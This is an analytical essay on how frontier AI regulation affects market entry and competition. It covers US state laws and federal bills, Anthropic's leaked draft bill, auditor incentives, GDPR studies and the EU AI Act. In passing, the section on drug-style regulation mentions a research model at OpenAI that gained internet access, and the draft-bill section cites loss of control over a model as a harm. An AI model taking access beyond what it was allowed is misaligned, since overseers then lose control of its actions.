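State legislatures wrote the first American laws aimed at frontier developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in mid-2026, according to KPMG (2026). These laws mostly require companies to publish how they manage the worst risks and to report serious incidents. None requires approval before a company trains or releases a model. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

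### Duties on each side of the line

The state laws use two thresholds. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Because the revenue test applies only to the "large" category, as FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out, a small company that trains a big enough model still has some duties. In California they are:

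| Company | Main duties |
|---|---|
| No model above 10²⁶ operations | None under SB 53 |
| Frontier developer with revenue up to $500 million | Publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and not punish staff who report catastrophic dangers |
| Large frontier developer | All of the above, plus publish and follow a safety framework, summarize risk assessments for each new model, report on risks from models used inside the company, and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns |

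The frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, which California defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation. New York allows fines of $3 million for repeat violations and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois also requires large developers to hire independent auditors, a requirement advocates had failed to get into the other two laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

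The large category probably covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, and few, if any, others. Fines of this size would hardly affect their finances, so the laws depend more on what the disclosures reveal. The Carnegie Endowment's study *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, then lets government bodies check what the companies say about them. The study lists which companies to cover among the choices California still faces in putting the law into practice.

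Under SB 53, California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for having a weak one. A developer can drop a promise by publishing a new framework and explaining the change. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause after the law took effect. The law makes it harder to break a promise secretly, but it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep promises vague.

### How a threshold selects

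These laws barely hinder new companies, because a start-up below the computing threshold pays nothing to comply. Unlike the capital rule for nineteenth-century banks, which raised the cost of starting a bank, a size threshold adds costs only as a company grows.

Some firms stay small to avoid regulation. Many French labor rules apply only to firms with at least 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. An AI company could similarly keep a model's training just below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It might lose little, because it can also improve the model's answers by using more computing power to answer each query.

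The number of operations is therefore an imperfect measure of danger. Critics of SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, warned that a threshold nobody could update might catch routine development while missing smaller models that became dangerous through more efficient training (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

A fixed threshold also covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful training operations a second and rents for about $2 an hour. A training run of 10²⁶ operations therefore takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs around $140 million. If the price halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost $35 million in five years, which many more start-ups could afford.

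*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts that 45 to 148 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and that 103 to 306 will exceed 10²⁵. A threshold that rose with the largest training run, covering every model within a factor of ten of it, would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. One company may train several models, so the number of companies would grow more slowly.

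California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes, which take effect only if the legislature adopts them. Until it does, the revenue test exempts most newcomers from the heavier duties.

### What the rules cost just above the line

The best available estimate of compliance costs is crude. In 2025, Will Rinehart of AEI used several language models to estimate the work needed to comply with an early version of New York's bill. The first-year estimates ranged from about 1,100 to 2,800 hours. At $200 an hour, the higher figure comes to $560,000.

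Illinois's audits could cost much more, because an auditor may need to test models as well as read documents. The table's figure of $5 million a year for audits is only a guess.

| | Company just above the line | Giant |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $510 million | $400 billion |
| Paperwork ($0.56 million) | 0.11% of revenue | 0.00014% |
| Paperwork and audit ($5.56 million) | 1.1% of revenue | 0.0014% |

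A fixed compliance cost usually weighs more on a smaller company, and here the burden is almost 800 times heavier. A larger company with more models to document would pay somewhat more, which narrows the gap a little. But even the smaller company can easily afford the paperwork, which costs less than half a percent of what it spent to train a model above the threshold.

The audit could matter more. If the company keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, the paperwork and audit together cost about 11% of that profit. A company whose sales had leveled off near $500 million would therefore have a reason to stay below the revenue threshold, but a fast-growing one would not, because doubling its revenue from $450 million to $900 million at the same margin would add $45 million in profit. So the state laws are unlikely to hold back the companies most likely to challenge the leaders.

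### Regulating the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should regulate the company as a whole. They suggested covering companies that spend above some amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year. A company can be dangerous because of how it guards its models, what it uses them for internally or how it treats staff who raise concerns, and none of these depends on the size of one training run. A spending test is also harder to avoid by training a slightly smaller model, and it continues to exempt start-ups as computing gets cheaper.

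The state laws are partly entity-based, since whether a company has the heavier duties depends on its revenue, and some of those duties concern the whole company. But revenue and spending both measure wealth, so thresholds based on them exempt companies that could not pay for a disaster. If a company with $20 million built a dangerous model by modifying someone else's, an entity-based law would not cover it. This gap matters little while only the richest companies can build the most dangerous models, but it will matter more if the capabilities of today's largest models become cheap to reproduce.

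### Three federal bills as entry rules

Members of Congress had put forward three serious frontier AI proposals by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Does a company need approval before release? | Who evaluates the models? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No | Independent organizations |
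| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Yes | Independent organizations |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | No general approval requirement, but models must meet government standards and the Commerce Secretary can block them | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

Of the three, only MONITOR would create a full licensing regime for advanced models. FRONTIER would do the least to control entry, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. SAFE falls between them, with an approval process somewhat like that of the 1938 American drug law, which let a company sell a drug unless officials objected. But Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest, partly because the government would test models before internal use as well as before release. SAFE also includes a liability clause.

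Requiring approval would be harder on a company with little cash. A start-up with $100 million that spends $20 million a month would run out of money during a six-month review if it couldn't sell its model until the review ended, whereas a company with other products would still have income. The regulator might also take longer to review an unfamiliar company, as Carpenter's model predicts a neutral drug regulator would. Exempting companies with low revenue would protect most start-ups but also let them release models without review.

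SAFE would also let CAISI, the federal center that tests AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they put into developing them. Who benefits would depend on the form of the limit. Letting every company improve by 20% a year would keep the leader ahead, while a fixed ceiling on capabilities would let the others catch up and make the industry less concentrated. The FAA set a similar limit on Boeing's monthly output of 737 MAX jets, although it applied to only one company.

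Of the three proposals, only SAFE was bipartisan in early December, with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. None of the bills would now override stronger state laws. In July, FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

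Without MONITOR, developers may still face informal licensing. Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does when it tells companies to restrict models. Under a formal process, the government could publish its criteria and companies could challenge a refusal in court. The Center for American Progress wants such safeguards whenever the government tries to restrict a model, including mandatory disclosures and access to courts. Without them, a company's prospects could depend on how well it gets along with officials. A start-up with no office in Washington would be at a disadvantage, but so might a large company that has quarreled with the government.

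### Anthropic's draft bill and the capture argument

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The draft allows an unusually direct test of regulatory capture because the company wrote it. Critics accused Anthropic of imposing costs on start-ups and of protecting large developers from the government, which are nearly opposite complaints.

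David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised the Trump administration on AI, made the first accusation the next day, writing that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He objected that it treated models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. In November, he added that this threshold was about a hundredth of the computing behind leading models and that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

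Sacks is right that 10²⁵ is a low threshold. At the prices used above, a company could cross it for about $14 million. But Anthropic based the draft on a policy framework it had published in June, which included a second test. According to *Behind a Secret Draft*, Chen Yuli's (2026) article for the Chinese site Huxiu, a company also needed more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. Chen counts only five companies that meet both tests: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

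Chen still argues that established companies could adapt most cheaply and that newcomers would face a very high cost of entry. Under these thresholds, though, a newcomer would not face that cost until it was already large. Sacks's word "eventually" is easier to defend. Anysphere, founded in 2022, passed $500 million in annualized revenue within about three years by selling the coding tool Cursor. As more start-ups grow that fast and 10²⁵ operations get cheaper, the law would cover more of them. They would be successful companies by then, so this is weak evidence of a plan to keep out competitors.

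The second accusation was that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over the model. The Commerce Department would then need a federal court order, and other agencies could not halt the model on their own.

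Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

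Companies would also choose their own evaluators, who could certify themselves. The legal researcher Charlie Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft barred companies from making an evaluator's pay depend on its findings, but a company could still hire a different evaluator for the next audit.

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that Bullock's worry is realistic. Industrial plants there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers instead assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants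 then polluted less. AI dangers are harder to measure than smoke, so a dishonest or lazy evaluator would be harder to catch. The same problem could affect Illinois's audits and the independent organizations in FRONTIER and MONITOR, depending on who chooses and checks them.

Anthropic defended the purpose of the draft but conceded some details. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). He said the company would revise the language that overrode state laws, and that it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds, which it had copied from California.

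Copying California's numbers made the draft much weaker than California's law in one respect. California uses the numbers, such as the threshold of 50 casualties, to define the dangers that companies must plan for. The draft used them to limit when the government could act, and officials also had to prove that the danger was imminent.

Mowshowitz argues that the government should be able to take a model down first and let the company challenge the decision afterward, because some AI disasters could be permanent. He also points out that the government's only source of information from inside a company might be an evaluator the company picked. In December, Amodei said he had not read the legislative text and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

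The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss distinguish the familiar kind of regulatory capture, in which companies use rules to keep out competitors, from "corrosive" capture, in which they weaken the rules that apply to themselves. The draft fits corrosive capture better. Its protections against the government would have helped all five large developers, and its costs would have fallen on them too. The 17 AI policy experts whom Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed for a 2024 study also worried mainly about weak or missing regulation.

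Capture is only one possible explanation for the draft. The government had recently told Anthropic to restrict two of its models, so the company had reason to fear arbitrary orders whether or not it wanted weak safety rules. Hashim thinks the draft was the company's attempt to protect itself from a "capricious executive branch". Carpenter objected to Stigler's method because knowing who would gain from a rule does not establish why someone proposed it.

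Companies can also influence rules because they have most of the expertise. OpenAI published its own federal blueprint on June 2, the day after a White House executive order on advanced AI (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, has since joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on the study, has joined OpenAI. These moves don't show that their work was biased, but a new regulator would have to hire from the same small group of people and might struggle to match what developers pay.

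### The case for a drug-style regulator

The legal scholar Andrew Tutt made an early case for prior approval in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He argued that courts would struggle with complex algorithms because it is hard to predict their behavior and to assign responsibility for harm. He proposed a specialist agency that could build expertise, sort algorithms by risk and require approval for the most dangerous.

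Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues added reasons specific to frontier models in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse, and a model can spread quickly once it is available. The last is the strongest argument for checking a model before release, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. The team suggested licenses as one way to enforce safety standards. Several members worked at leading AI companies, which critics of licensing saw as a warning sign.

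Carpenter himself is doubtful about simply copying the FDA. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), he and Carson Ezell list several ways in which frontier AI fits approval regulation poorly:

- Officials would have trouble defining the product. A pill stays the same after approval, whereas a developer can update a model and a customer can connect it to new tools.
- Nobody can yet list all the ways a model might cause harm, let alone estimate the chance of each, so a trial may not test for the right ones.
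- Harm can spread beyond the people who chose to use the product.
- Many companies and individuals shape a model between its training and its final use.

Carpenter and Ezell do not rule out approval, but they think regulators could first learn from lighter rules and better tests, which is close to the reasoning behind SB 53. The evidence on medical devices also suggests that approval works more smoothly once a regulator can tell applicants what to prove, but it does not support skipping review of new products.

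A requirement that applies only at release would also miss dangers from models still inside the company. A drug can't harm the public while it sits in a laboratory, but the model that gained internet access at OpenAI in September was still a research model. SAFE covers internal use, so it handles this danger better.

The time a review takes would be another difficulty. Even a fast FDA review takes months, and a similar delay could use up most of a model's time at the frontier. The delay would hurt developers less if they all faced it, because none would lose ground to a domestic rival, but foreign developers could catch up.

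Drug approval changed the mix of firms mainly by driving small companies out of research. Frontier AI has few small companies, so licensing would probably do less harm of this kind at first. The greater danger may be that the license comes to protect the five companies already experienced with the regulator. How much it protects them would depend on whether the regulator publishes its tests early enough for a sixth company to prepare.

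### How a weak rule can lower safety

A legislature that cautiously starts with a weak AI safety rule can do harm, as Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025). Their model has a developer that builds a general AI system and a specialist that adapts it for one purpose, such as medical advice. The two agree in advance how to share the revenue, and then each decides how much to invest in safety and performance.

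A made-up example shows how a weak rule on the specialist alone can backfire. The developer can supply a system with a safety level of 6, which costs it $3 million, or 3, which costs $0.5 million. Safer products sell better, and the developer and the specialist share revenue equally. Raising the system's safety level from 3 to 5 would cost the specialist $5 million and increase its revenue by only $4 million, so it won't do this voluntarily.

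| Rule | Developer supplies | Final safety | Total revenue | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | $20 million | $7 million |
| None | 3 | 3 | $10 million | $4.5 million |
| Specialist must reach 5 | 6 | 6 | $20 million | $7 million |
| Specialist must reach 5 | 3 | 5 | $18 million | $8.5 million |

Without a rule, the developer earns more by supplying the safer system. Once the law makes the specialist responsible for reaching a safety level of 5, the developer can supply the cheaper system and leave the specialist to fix it. The final product's safety falls from 6 to 5, and the specialist's profit falls from $10 million to $4 million. A smaller specialist might leave the market.

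The rule backfires because it applies only to the specialist and requires less than the companies would have done anyway. Laufer and colleagues find that a suitable standard for both companies can instead raise safety and performance and leave both companies better off, since each can count on the other to invest. Their model doesn't include firms entering or failing, and no one has tested whether real developers behave this way.

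The state laws avoid this problem because they apply to developers, but a law that regulated only the uses of AI might not. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026) argues that regulating uses within a country is broadly feasible, but that the structure of frontier development weakens traditional regulation of developers. A legislature that regulated only uses because that is easier would put the duty on hospitals, banks and small software companies. If its standard was also low, developers could spend less on safety while the companies with the least control over the model paid to repair it.

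## The European Union under its data protection law and the AI Act

The American state laws are too new for anyone to have measured their effect on which firms survive. The European Union's AI Act is only slightly older, but an earlier EU law gives some idea of what to expect. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organizations may use personal data, has applied since May 25, 2018. Like the AI Act, it covers foreign companies that serve Europeans.

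Under GDPR, a company can use personal data without a license, but it needs a legal basis, such as a person's consent, for each use, and it has to document what it does with the data. Regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

### Websites kept their largest vendors

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell ads, host videos or count visitors. These vendors usually handle visitors' personal data, so under GDPR each one became a legal risk to the website. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) tracks more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. The researchers visited each site repeatedly through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors the site contacted.

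One week after GDPR took effect, the sites used 15% fewer vendors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mainly because of Google and Facebook. A large vendor can gain market share this way without finding new customers. Suppose 100 websites each use Google and one small vendor, giving Google half of the 200 contracts. If 30 sites drop their small vendor, the number of contracts falls by 15% and Google's share rises to 59%.

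Concentration did not depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites, not their users, made the choice. A website may have kept Google because its service was better or because it seemed more likely to comply with the law. A hospital choosing an AI supplier might also prefer a familiar one if the hospital shares the legal risk.

By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had returned to their old levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was 6.3% higher. The effect may have lasted longer, because websites had been adding vendors for over a decade and might otherwise have used even more. Weak enforcement probably contributed to the recovery. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. The Marketing Science Institute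 and a George Mason University program on privacy helped fund the study.

### Apps that left and apps that never appeared

GDPR may have had a larger effect on phone apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 600,000 apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, compared with a usual 100,000 a quarter. In total, about a third of all apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%.

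The apps that left had only about 3.3% of all use, so most people would hardly have missed them. The new apps that were never released probably mattered more. Developers can't easily predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that deters half of new apps also deters many good ones. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the total number of new apps. Janßen and colleagues used a model of demand to estimate that the lack of new apps would eventually reduce the benefit to users by 32%, before counting any gain in privacy.

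Privacy improved modestly. The share of new apps that asked for a sensitive permission, such as access to the user's location or contacts, fell from about 50% to 44%, although it had already been falling. The change among existing apps came partly from which apps left. Within one quarter, 29.7% of the apps that asked for a sensitive permission left, compared with 15.6% of the others. If half of all apps had asked for one beforehand, these exits alone would have reduced the share to about 45%.

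Exits made much less difference to what people used. Weighted by use, the share of apps asking for a sensitive permission fell from 75% to 71%. Even if every departing app had asked for one, their exit would explain less than one percentage point of that drop, because so few people used them. The rest must have come from apps that changed, new apps, or users switching to less intrusive apps.

GDPR may not have caused most of the exits. It applies to any app that Europeans use, so Janßen and colleagues had no good comparison group. In the following year, 42.1% of apps from EU developers left, but so did 37.7% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. Martin and von Grafenstein's *Innovation and the GDPR* (2026), a review of the research, reports further doubts: Google was purging low-quality apps from its store, Apple's store had no similar exodus, and Europe provided less than 18%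 of the Play Store's app revenue. Janßen and colleagues say Google's purges came well before or well after the exits, but that does not explain why apps stayed in Apple's store.

The evidence on new apps is better, because their number fell by about half in Apple's store too, although a worldwide slowdown in the app business could also have caused that. The study's survey of 650 German app developers is more direct evidence. One in seven said they had removed an app because of GDPR, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. GDPR therefore probably led developers to remove some apps and not launch others, but fewer than the headline figures suggest. The German state of Baden-Württemberg helped fund the study.

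### Investors became more cautious about young European companies

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture investment in the EU and the United States from January 2014 to April 2019. After GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26.1% relative to American deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was 34% for early-stage deals and 30.3% for companies up to three years old. It was largest in the first six months, and the data end less than a year after GDPR took effect.

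European investment can grow and still fall relative to American investment. If American deals rose from 100 to 150 a month and European deals from 100 to 111, Europe would have 26% fewer deals than if it had kept pace. Venture investment in the EU did grow until 2021. Because the comparison is with the United States, anything else that favored American start-ups after May 2018 could look like an effect of GDPR.

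*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) partly addresses this problem by also comparing industries that use a lot of personal data with industries that use little. A general boom in American start-ups would affect both kinds of industry and so cancel out. In data-heavy European industries, deals with American investors and no EU investors still fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison. Some doubt remains, because a boom limited to American companies that use a lot of data, such as AI companies, would not cancel out. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018), an early version of the first study, disclosed support from the NET Institute and Data Catalyst.

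Martin and von Grafenstein concluded that GDPR had done significant harm on balance, especially to young and small firms, although they had expected to find little effect on innovation. Most of the effects researchers have measured are small, however. In German survey data up to 2020, companies' total sales from innovation did not fall, but they shifted slightly from products new to the market toward products new only to the company. GDPR also created demand for compliance software, and many start-ups entered that business, but American firms came to dominate it.

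*A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation* (Yun, 2024) reviewed 31 studies and also found modest privacy gains and costs that fell more heavily on small firms. The two reviews draw on many of the same studies, so their agreement adds only a little evidence.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

The AI Act bans a few uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring. It also sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants, and separate duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Frontier models are general-purpose models.

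| General-purpose model | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Keep technical documents for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content |
| Open, without systemic risk | Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content |
| With systemic risk, open or closed | All the ordinary duties, plus test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents |

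The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to persuade the European Commission, the EU's executive body, that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also decide that a model trained with fewer operations poses systemic risk.

Under the AI Act, developers can release a general-purpose model without prior approval, so the Act is not a licensing system for these models. But the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model and have it taken off the European market. Its AI Office began enforcing developers' duties under the Act on August 2, 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

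The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a tenth of the one in the American state laws, and it comes with no revenue test. At the chip prices used earlier, a start-up could cross it for about $14 million and would then have the same basic duties as Google. The Commission can raise the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A start-up that stays below this threshold can therefore build a product on an existing model without taking on the developer's duties, which keeps the cost of entry fairly low.

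The open-model exemption also lowers the cost of entry for developers that let anyone use, modify and share their models. The license must allow this without disqualifying restrictions. Meta's Llama licenses require very large companies to ask for permission, which is a kind of restriction that disqualifies a model under the Commission's guidelines. The exemption may help small developers and researchers, who can then inspect and improve each other's work. But it also favors developers that cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so it matters a great deal whether the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a good guide to danger.

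### Fines that weigh more on small model developers

As passed in 2024, the Act lets the Commission fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limits apply to breaches of the rules on high-risk systems, except that a small company faces the lower of the two.

| Maximum fine | Company with €10 million in revenue | Company with €100 billion in revenue |
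|---|---|---|
| General-purpose model | €15 million | €3 billion |
| High-risk system | €0.3 million | €3 billion |

A small developer of a general-purpose model could therefore be fined up to one and a half times its yearly revenue, while the giant would pay at most 3% of its own. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, however. A small developer may also have too little money to pay such a fine, and the threat would then do little to make it more careful but would still worry its investors.

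Small companies get other relief, such as simpler documents and priority access to regulatory "sandboxes", where they can test products under supervision. The simplification law described below (European Union, 2026) added definitions of small and mid-sized companies to clarify how the Act treats them. The mid-sized group extends to companies with fewer than 750 employees, so a growing company keeps some relief after it passes the usual limit of 250.

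### The dates that moved

In November 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the Act, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed the high-risk rules but left the duties for general-purpose models in place.

| Rules | Old date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
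| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates for the high-risk rules. The law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, that ban took effect on December 2, 2026, along with a duty to mark AI-generated content from systems already on sale in August.

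The postponement gives small companies more time to raise money before they have to comply. It also favors companies that had not prepared over those that had, since a firm that hired compliance staff for August 2026 now has to pay them for another 16 months before its competitors need any. If companies come to expect delays, the cautious ones will be at a disadvantage each time.

Until the end of 2027, the Act's main duties fall on the companies that build models, rather than on the specialists that adapt them for hiring or medicine. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari found that a weak rule on specialists alone could let model developers spend less on safety, and the Act at least avoids that danger during this period.

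### Who signed the Code of Practice

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the duties for general-purpose models. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters cover transparency, copyright and safety, and the safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

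A company that doesn't sign the code of practice must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. But signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 14 others |
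| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI |
| Did not sign | Meta, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and others |

The names of the full signatories come from the European Commission's list. The article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names the main companies that stayed out. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories, so the list has since become shorter. At least one small firm, Accexible, is no longer on it, for unclear reasons.

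A voluntary code can show which companies are careful if signing takes less extra work for them than for others. A developer that already tests its models for dangerous abilities has little to add, while one that doesn't would have to hire a team. The list of signatories partly fits this idea. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which have the best grades in the AI Safety Index, signed the whole Code, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek did not. Mistral also signed the whole Code, but it failed the index.

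The Code also covers matters other than safety, so a company's refusal to sign is weak evidence of its attitude to danger. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta complained of legal uncertainty and said the Code went beyond the Act.

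It is harder to tell whether signing the Code changed any company's behavior. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reports that OpenAI explained how its practices matched the Code in July 2026, just before enforcement began. OpenAI may have changed its practices to match the Code, or it may have described what it was already doing.

Enforcement has started with requests for information. In November 2026, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many had occurred and how the companies had changed their practices in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, also describes an open letter asking the EU to enforce the Act fully and to check the computing power and test results that developers report, because the heaviest duties depend on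 companies' own declarations. An October issue, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), reported criticism that enforcement was slow and had limited resources.

Website vendors recovered quickly from GDPR while regulators were issuing no fines in their industry. If the AI Office is equally slow to issue fines, companies that spend heavily on compliance could fall behind those that wait to see what they can get away with.

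### Products that reached Europe late

A company can respond to European rules by keeping a product out of Europe, which changes who competes there even if no company closes. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but not to the EU until July, after the Irish data regulator had asked for more information. Meta launched its AI assistant in the United States in September 2023 and in the EU in March 2025, with fewer features. Apple delayed its main AI features in the EU until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law.

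In July 2024, Meta said it would withhold from the EU its models that handle images as well as text, because it found European regulation unpredictable. Its license for Llama 3.2, released that September, did not let companies based in the EU use those models, but it did let Europeans use products that other companies had built with them. An American start-up could therefore sell an app built on these models in Paris, but a French start-up was not allowed to build one.

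The AI Act probably caused few of these delays, because its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Companies mostly blamed the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act. Their explanations may be self-serving, since a company that dislikes a rule gains from blaming it for a late product.

A delayed launch can give local developers time to find customers before a large rival arrives, but it also holds up European companies that would have built the rival's product into their own.

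### What European developers asked for

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for general-purpose models with voluntary codes. Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha had been lobbying against strict rules for models, fearing that such rules would keep Europe from producing competitors to American companies. The final Act kept binding rules but applied the heaviest ones only to models above the computing threshold, which very few exceeded at the time.

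In July 2025, the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main remaining duties, though Mistral still signed the Code. The Omnibus later delayed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 to 16 months but did not delay those for general-purpose models.

The European developers were smaller than their American rivals and wanted lighter rules for everyone, or at least for companies their size, so this lobbying doesn't look like incumbents using regulation to keep out entrants. Airbus and other large companies had a different reason to object, because they mainly use AI in their own products and would bear the cost of the high-risk rules.

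### Estimates of cost, and the missing evidence on entry

The best-known cost estimates date from 2021, before the Act took its final form, and cover high-risk systems. In a Commission-funded study, researchers estimated that setting up a quality management system would cost a company without one €193,000 to €330,000. The upper figure is 3.3% of annual revenue for a company with €10 million in sales and a negligible share for a very large company.

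The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, used the study's figures to predict that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Researchers from the original study objected that their highest figures applied only to high-risk systems at companies without suitable controls in place. The €31 billion estimate is therefore probably much too high.

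In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups, 16% were considering giving up AI development or moving outside the EU. The German organization appliedAI, which works with companies to promote AI, ran the survey with start-up associations. Considering a move is much easier than making one, and members of such groups may be unusually worried about regulation.

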